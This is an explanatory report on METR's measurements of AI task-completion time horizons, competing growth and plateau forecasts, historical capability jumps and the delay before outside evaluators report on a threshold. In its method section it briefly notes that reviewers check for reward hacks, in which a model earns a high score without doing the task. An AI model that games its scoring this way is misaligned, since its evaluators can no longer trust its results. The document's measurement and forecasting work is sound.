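Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and they have doubled faster since about 2024. Measurements from 2026 are strong evidence against the most specific plateau forecast, which implied a ceiling of three or four hours. They don't show whether growth sped up once or is still speeding up, and they can't rule out a ceiling above 16 hours, because METR's tests are unreliable in that range.

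### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation turns test results into a horizon:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
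2. An AI model attempts every task six times, using software that gives it tools and lets it take many steps. A program scores the results. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

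If h is the model's horizon, t the length of a task and p the chance of success, the curve in the third step is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log2 h − log2 t)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of five hours and a β of 0.5 would complete 76% of one-hour tasks and 27% of 20-hour tasks.

The first three steps don't use release dates, so nothing in the method forces the horizons onto a straight line. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen therefore describe the exponential trend as a purely empirical finding.

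A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths also reflect how long the work takes people METR hires, who are new to the project. Someone who already knows it could often finish sooner.

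An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't test every release. After an update in May 2026, its page still listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR's chart can therefore lag behind the most capable models, which reduces the warning it gives.

### From seven months to about four

In March 2025, METR reported that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the test. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and more than twice as many tasks that take people eight hours or longer. The doubling time depends on the test version and the starting date.

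| Version | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| 1.1 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The 3.6 months in the earlier worked example lies between the last two figures for version 1.1, which are 4.3 and 2.9 months. Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, which suggests acceleration. If growth had been exponential at a constant rate, all three columns would show about the same doubling time.

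Growth since 2023 looks about a quarter faster in version 1.1 of METR's estimates than in the original, mostly because the new set of tasks changed the estimates for the same models. It lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days in version 1.1 and 129 to 211 days in the original.

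Shorter periods give even less consistent results. On the version 1.1 tasks, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about five minutes, o3 (April 2025) of 121 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 73 days between the first two models and every 158 days between the last two. Cotra's figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling in about 60 days. Someone watching only the latest models could have seen a slowdown in late 2025 and record growth ten weeks later.

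METR published its latest time horizon update on 20 November 2026, with tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

### A ceiling of about three hours

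In February 2026, Ge and colleagues reanalysed METR's original measurements of 15 frontier models. METR had rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. Ge's team fitted one anyway and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They concluded that the data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

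A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling the horizon on that date gives the ceiling. In METR's original data, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The newest model in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached 173 minutes in November, 84% of that ceiling. Extending the curve to early February 2026 gives a best horizon of about 3.2 hours.

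Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and Cotra puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Version 1.1 raised METR's estimates for recent models by between 11% and 55%, and adjusting the ceiling by the same percentages to make it comparable gives 3.8 to 5.3 hours. Even 5.3 hours is less than half the central estimate for Opus 4.6 and only just reaches the bottom of its 95% range.

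In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper by Ge's team, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a model the paper didn't include. This estimate was an earlier hint that horizons had passed the ceiling, since it was 40% higher, but its range of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to settle the question. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tests can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR would not have needed that warning if horizons had levelled off at three to five hours.

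These measurements refute one curve, but a ceiling is still possible. Ge's team said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their point about fragility still holds, although it applies to their own curve too.

The errors Ge's team reported are also weaker evidence than they seem. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the units are minutes, as in METR's data, typical misses are about five and 18 minutes. But the team fitted the S-curve to raw horizons, the same quantity they used to score it, while METR fits logarithms, which gives the S-curve an advantage. A more flexible exponential model in the same paper had an error of 2,875. That model includes METR's exponential as a special case, so its poor score must come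 from how the team fitted it, not from its shape.

### The two-part model

Ge's team also offered an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added to it:

h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

Here b is the quality of base models and r is the quality of reasoning. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The fit puts the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from larger base models were running out.

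This model allows much more growth than the single S-curve. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the reasoning factor and the base factor would each less than double after June 2026. The horizon is their product, so it would grow less than fourfold, and probably not much more than twofold, because the base factor had already been levelling off for 18 months by then.

The two-part model's forecast was close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the early 2026 measurements test both. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5's original 138 minutes gives about 4.4 hours in early February 2026. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon is 12 hours, and even the low end of its range is above 4.4 hours. The two-part model and the seven-month exponential were probably both too slow.

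Ge's team also prove a result about the product of k equally steep S-curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. The product at first grows exponentially at an average rate of k, and the rate falls by one each time a technology levels off. With four technologies, the doubling time is twice as long once two have levelled off. METR's doubling times got shorter instead, which the simplified theorem doesn't explain. The fitted model can still produce a speed-up, because reasoning contributes only in AI models trained for it.

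Ge's team also argue that exponential growth will end if breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning stop. This conditional claim is harder to refute, because if horizons keep doubling, a defender can always add a third technology to the product. The claim is testable only with a date for the end of the current phase, and Ge's team gave mid-2026. METR's November update reports continued growth, which counts against that date.

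### One speed-up or continuing acceleration

Curves other than an exponential also fit METR's data. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss replaced METR's separate fits with one statistical model for all tasks and AI models. Moss's model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, while METR's method treats them as equally hard. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. They predicted left-out results about equally well but gave different forecasts.

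| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

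The brackets give 95% ranges. Moss warns that they are too narrow because his model treats the human times as exact. With linear growth, he estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1.

The one-month dates probably refer to calendar months. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and doubling every 4.3 months, time horizons would reach a month of full-time work (167 hours) around September 2027, a year before the date in the table. A month of 720 hours fits the table's date much better. For a working month, the date for linear growth would therefore be about nine months earlier.

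Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR's data hardly changed the date he had assumed beforehand, so they provide almost no evidence about when such a date would be, or whether one exists. His power law allowed for either acceleration or slowing, and the data favoured acceleration.

A METR researcher replied that an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit data going back to 2019. Moss added the older models and found that all four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. He had not tried fitting a line with a break in it.

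In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight types of curve predicted later results. The candidates were a single straight line (exponential growth, for time horizons), a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five accelerating curves. The separate lines predicted best across three of the four measures: time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

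The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML V2, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have put less effort into training for such conditions, which may explain the result. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

Together, these analyses favour a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models over one constant exponential, but they are much weaker evidence that the doubling time will keep shrinking. The speed-up already makes a large difference to when models would reach the 167-hour threshold, which is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. Those doublings would take 27 months at seven months each, 16 months at 4.3 and 11 months at 2.9.

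Part of the speed-up could be temporary. Epoch AI links it to several changes that happened at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer increases the share of its computing power that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, while its total computing power grows fivefold a year. Computing power for reinforcement learning would grow about 35-fold a year during those two years. After that, the share can at most double, so computing power for reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than the total.

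AI's own contribution to research could instead make time horizons grow faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on a METR study of Anthropic published on 5 November. METR estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not on time horizons. If five index points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a doubling time of four months would shrink to two, with a range of 1.3 to 3.1 months. But the study covers only one company, and heavy redactions make it hard for outsiders to check.

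Growth looks faster still when the time horizon is defined relative to human reliability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so it measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people are. It finds that this length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that models will match people on tasks of all lengths around 2026 or 2027.

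Much of that difference can come from how the new measure is defined. It is the point where two sloping curves cross, one for the model and one for people. If success falls with slope β for the model and b for people, steady improvement in the model moves the crossing point β/(β − b) times as fast as it moves the 50% horizon. When b is 72% of β, the ratio is 3.6, enough to turn 6.8 months into 1.9 without any extra progress. If the slopes are nearly equal, a tiny error in either can move the crossing point a long way. The comparison with people is useful, but the 1.9 months is not good evidence that ability is growing more than three times as fast as METR estimates.

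### What a doubling measures

Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take between two and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI, so a doubling of the time horizon within that range reflects less improvement in ability.

Two models that replace METR's straight-line relation with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems had lower estimated errors than the METR-style baseline on all 12 measures of how well they predicted left-out tasks. Horizon estimates changed most for systems that METR had put between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates lay outside METR's 95% ranges. The methods nearly agreed on the newest and strongest systems.

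The trend is still exponential after this correction, but its meaning changes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability on the tasks, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They suspect that METR's method may have inadvertently measured this ability instead of a literal task length. METR's chart would then be a good record of progress on the whole set of tasks, but a rise from four to 15 minutes would be weak evidence of the length of tasks that a model can do.

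Running an AI model six times on one task is also far less informative than testing it on six different tasks, because the attempts aren't independent. If they were, METR's type of statistical model would predict all successes or all failures in about 60% of sets of runs. The actual share is 83%.

The other weak point is the data on how long the tasks take people. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In a reply to Moss, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

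In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The ranges around the horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time hardly changed. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Tasks look shorter than they are when only successful attempts are counted. Correcting for this raises the whole trend line without making it much steeper.

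METR's trend would be too slow if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. If, for illustration, the recorded times were right for short tasks but half what they should be for five-hour tasks, the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 would be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5. The doubling time would then be about 13% shorter, which would mean less warning.

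Statistical settings affect estimates for the latest models most. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) describes a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of growth if horizons double every 4.3 months.

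The 80% horizons need more caution. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two adjustable values, so it can't fit success on easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its fitted 50% horizon might rise from 5 hours to 5.5 while the curve's slope, β, falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The 80% horizon would then drop from 44 minutes to 30, even though the model got no worse at any task. An apparent slowdown in 80% horizons may therefore come from the curve's formula.

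### Beyond 16 hours

The 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. One measurement near the top of the test therefore can't show whether growth is on trend. Cotra explains that long tasks are scarce, that the times for many of them are estimates, and that models had nearly saturated the set. Going from 16 hours to the 167-hour threshold takes 3.4 doublings, or 10 to 15 months at the recent paces. On the older tasks, a plateau in that range would look the same as continued doubling.

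Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills have become more difficult to measure. METR tried to extend the measurements in its November update, which includes open-ended work as well as longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

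These results show that AI ability is uneven, but not that it is growing slowly. Evaluators would need several scores after a first score of zero to measure a trend. METR's earlier work in other fields found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. It also found that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than a program checking it. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests the same gap.

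The relation between task length and difficulty may also change beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line as today's, and think another flat or steep stretch is quite plausible. If difficulty hardly rises between a day and a month, a small improvement in ability could produce most of the remaining doublings at once. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall there while ability keeps improving at the same pace.

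## Have past capability jumps been foreseen?

Some extrapolations of measured trends have predicted when AI would cross a threshold to within about a year. Expert guesses and forecasting tournaments have missed by three to ten years or more. Early forecasts tended to overestimate the speed of progress, while most of the recent ones about mathematics and software have underestimated it.

### Jumps in the history of technology

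The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures a jump by how early it came:

jump in years = (new level − last level)/(past progress per year) − years since last level

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that pace.

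The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread across 20 of the trends. Of these jumps, 39 were of a century or more. Many occurred in trends so irregular that almost any new record would have looked like a jump. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that clearly broke with the past trend. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. Because the group looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, these figures are rough upper bounds for technology in general.

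Some jumps shrink or disappear when the expected trend is a different curve. On two measures of size, Royal Navy ships made 17 jumps of more than ten years ahead of the trend if growth was expected to be linear or exponential, but none if it was expected to be hyperbolic. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

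Progress in chess looks smooth by this standard. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. It finds only one notable smaller jump, equal to four years of progress, in 2008. Part of the 2008 jump came from hardware. Katja Grace notes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that the rating association switched to faster computers just as a strong new program took the lead, and that the average program gained 120 points at the time.

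AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, doesn't count as a ten-year jump either. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 15.3% in 2012, when AlexNet won. That put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend in raw error, or five years ahead on a logarithmic scale, but both estimates are weak because the trend rests on only two data points.

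But ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or about a 145,000-fold increase. To count as a ten-year jump, a model would have to go from one-minute tasks to tasks that take more than a year of full-time work. The absence of such jumps is therefore good evidence against some extreme scenarios, but little reassurance to anyone who needs two years of warning.

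### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also estimated how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. Other tasks took less time than chess and Go, whose figures appeared at the start.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
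| StarCraft | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The draughts estimate, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, could be as low as 33 years because the starting date is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures the time until AI reached a high professional level in the video game, not until it could beat every human player.

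The human ranges in the table differ greatly in width, so the crossing times alone don't show that AI now crosses the human range much faster. In chess, the range covers about 2,100 rating points, a 180,000-fold difference in playing strength. On ImageNet, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level by asking five people to try the task. Their median error was 19%, and a trained annotator's was 5.1%, less than a fourfold difference. A narrow range can also take a long time to cross. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, programs that diagnose this eye disease started just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it.

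Someone who waited for beginner-level performance before preparing for superhuman performance would therefore have had between three and 49 years.

### What Go ratings showed before AlphaGo

Go is not among the group's completed case studies of jumps, but enough ratings survive to reconstruct what a forecaster could have known.

In Grace's 2013 data, the best Go programs improved by about one dan (one step on the scale of strong players) a year. Zen, a leading program, later reached 6 dan on a popular Go server, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. In 2014 its rival Crazy Stone lost a match against a 6-dan amateur but won the first game. Progress then seemed to slow, and both programs were still at 6 dan in 2015.

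In the original AlphaGo paper, Silver et al. (2016) rated Go programs and the European champion, Fan Hui, on one Elo scale, where one amateur dan equals about 230 points. The last column of the table below shows how long each gain over Crazy Stone would have taken at one dan a year.

| Player | Elo rating | Points above Crazy Stone | Years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | – | – |
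| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 | 979 | 4.3 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| Lee Sedol (approximate) | 3,500 | 1,571 | 6.8 |

On this trend, a program would have matched Fan Hui in early 2020 and Lee Sedol in mid-2022. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee in March 2016, so it came four to six years early. Extra hardware explains only about one of those years, since the single-machine version was already almost as strong as Fan Hui.

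Nobody could have made that table before AlphaGo, because only AlphaGo's games against both Fan Hui and the other programs linked his rating to theirs. A forecaster in 2015 would probably have counted ranks instead. The best programs were three amateur ranks below 9 dan, which is around where the professional ranks begin on the AlphaGo team's chart, so the estimate would have been about three years. Forecasters who agreed on the trend could thus differ by as much as four years if they disagreed about where the threshold lay.

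By AI Impacts' method, the first AlphaGo was a jump of about five years. The ratings given earlier imply that the version that beat Lee added about two years and AlphaGo Master about four. None of these would count as a ten-year jump, but together they put Go programs about 11 years ahead of the old trend by January 2017.

Silver's team wrote that experts had thought a victory over a Go professional was at least a decade away. In the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, first published in March 2016, the policy researcher Miles Brundage objects that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously. When he asked the game researcher Michael Bowling in 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, Bowling said five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early.

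Yamashita's successful forecast is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks, because two errors in it largely cancelled out. Progress slowed after he made the forecast, and then a new method made up for most of the delay.

AlphaGo's own results gave outsiders little warning. AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind revealed the result only in late January 2016, six weeks before the match against Lee. Brundage then extrapolated from DeepMind's published results for different amounts of hardware and found that longer thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. The day before the match, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won by four games to one.

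### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that many people will try to build any valuable ability, and that someone will build a slightly worse version first because it is usually easier. Measures that people care about should therefore rise in modest steps, and weaker systems should already be changing the world before the strongest ones arrive. Christiano expects exceptions where few people have tried. His testable prediction is that world economic output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. Continuous progress in his sense can still be extremely fast.

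AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly argues that when a developer copies a new AI system onto many computers at once, the system will mostly replace slightly worse software already running on them.

Yudkowsky accepts that some measures of AI progress are smooth. In published debates with Christiano in 2021, he objected that people usually pick out the smooth measure afterwards, and that they can't use it to predict when a particular ability will appear. He expects people to keep being surprised by what AI can do even when the loss curve behaves as expected, and he thinks AI may have little effect on the economy before it becomes dangerous. He also points to evolution, since humans ended up building rockets with brains not very different from those of other apes. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for rocket-building, so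 a process aimed at such abilities might have produced them more gradually.

The range and speed of aeroplanes improved over many years, but planes had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could first fly the whole way. The record then improved by more than 300 years of progress at the earlier rate. People tracking aeroplane range could have foreseen this jump, but those watching only ships would have had no warning. People can use smooth measures to predict a jump if they know which measure matters and where its threshold lies.

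Go fits Christiano's exception. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier programs, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more hardware. Some game researchers had said beforehand that a company like Google could speed up progress. But Go counts against any simple claim that measured performance improves smoothly, because playing strength, which everyone was already tracking, jumped.

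Broad measures of language models have behaved more as Christiano would expect. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index rose without a jump on the scale of AlphaGo's, although growth in both sped up. Particular abilities have been harder to predict, as Yudkowsky would expect. The one clear disagreement the two men found to test was whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

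Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both he and Christiano had thought the result unlikely. Yudkowsky gave it 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so it only doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Christiano's prediction about economic output is still unresolved.

### Forecasts about mathematics and software

Other forecasters were even further off on mathematics. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for three years later. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress in another area, the ability of image classifiers to resist deliberately altered pictures.

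In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included the Olympiad question. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. In this case, knowing the field helped more than general forecasting skill.

METR's seven-month trend was much more accurate at first. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* finds that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than the trend predicted, so their horizons were only about 10% to 35% longer than predicted.

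Larger errors came in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so her forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative. Nobody can score her forecast precisely, because METR's tests are unreliable above 16 hours, but the models were clearly ahead of the pace she had expected.

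*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months. It predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning could no longer grow so fast. METR's November results don't show this slowdown, but the forecast extends through 2027.

A less prominent estimate in the same post already looks wrong. If the fast pace continued, models would have time horizons of around six months in early 2028, which the post suggested would probably be enough to make AI companies' research about twice as fast. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI had nearly that effect by autumn 2026. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 at the fast pace gives a time horizon of about 70 hours that November, compared with 1,000 hours for six months of full-time work. If these figures are roughly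 right, AI sped up research this much at a far shorter time horizon than the post suggested.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project made the most dramatic recent correction. In August 2026 it published updated forecasts from its model of AI research. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's study had surprised them. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

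Kokotajlo and the other forecasters focus on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029, and the others expected it later. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They checked this forecast with several methods.

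| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
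| Exponential trend in how much workers say AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them rely on the same METR study or on Anthropic's own data. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3-fold to threefold means AI itself contributed between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. At the low end of that range, the August model may not have been seriously wrong.

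The earliest date in the table is the least robust. It comes from the small share of model runs that matched the surprise, and those runs combine unusual assumptions. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model's forecasts moved later.

Lifland and colleagues had previously delayed one median by more than two years after correcting the errors in their AI 2027 model, but they now put the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The critics were right that the model did not justify its curve, but that does not show that events will move more slowly than it forecast. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their August model went wrong.

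### Trends, thresholds and new methods

Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. This would have required programs to gain roughly 190 rating points a year, but they gained about 43.

| Forecast | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: chess champion by 1967 | 1997, 30 years late | Trend: there were almost no data to fit |
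| Yamashita, 2011: superhuman Go by 2015 | 2016, one year late | Slower trend, mostly offset by a new method |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: about 50% on MATH by 2025 | 2022, three years early | New methods and more computing power |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold in 2035 | 2025, ten years early | New methods, especially reasoning training |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026: research twice as fast in early 2028 | Probably close by late 2026 | Threshold: the speed-up needed shorter horizons |
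| Manifold traders, May 2026: 4% chance of 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 this year | Reached in September | Threshold: faulty problems hid how close models were |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Apparently reached | Unclear: trend, threshold or both |

More data can correct an error about a trend. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, but withdrew the claim after seeing more data. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, progress had been roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012.

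To correct an error about a threshold, forecasters need separate evidence about what a given score means in practice, such as AlphaGo's games against a professional or a direct measurement of how much AI speeds up research. More data on the same curve cannot correct the error, and the separate evidence often arrives only when the threshold is close.

Past data can't show the effect of a method that doesn't exist yet, so people who assume that the limits of current methods are permanent can be badly wrong. Grace's 2013 report quotes the speech researcher Roger Moore, who thought that errors in transcribing conversation were approaching a floor of 20–50%. By 2016 Microsoft had used deep learning to reach an error rate of 5.9% on a standard test of telephone conversations.

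The forecasts in the table are not a fair sample, because surprising failures attract attention and people rarely write about an event that was given a 4% chance and did not happen. The recent underestimates also share causes, mainly reasoning training and fast growth in computing power, so they are not independent evidence that the next forecast will be too low.

Forecasters can still allow for new methods without knowing what they will be. AlexNet was three to five years ahead of its trend, and the first AlphaGo was about five. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 added about two years of progress at the old pace. These are famous cases, so a typical new method probably adds less. But they came only a few years apart, so a ten-year forecast that leaves no room for another one assumes an unusually long gap.

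## How much of the notice is left for acting on it?

Notice starts when a model is measured, but nobody can act on the result until someone has judged it and people have agreed on a response. In a well-documented case from 2026, nearly four months passed before outsiders learned that a company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. Such delays don't automatically shrink when progress speeds up, so they can use up all the notice. But AI models are less reliable at real research work than at benchmark tasks, so some thresholds may be further away than benchmark trends suggest.

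### From a model to a decision

Anthropic's safety framework includes an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. So four weeks passed before the evaluators started, their work took eleven weeks, and METR published a week after that.

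People inside Anthropic knew more in the meantime. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

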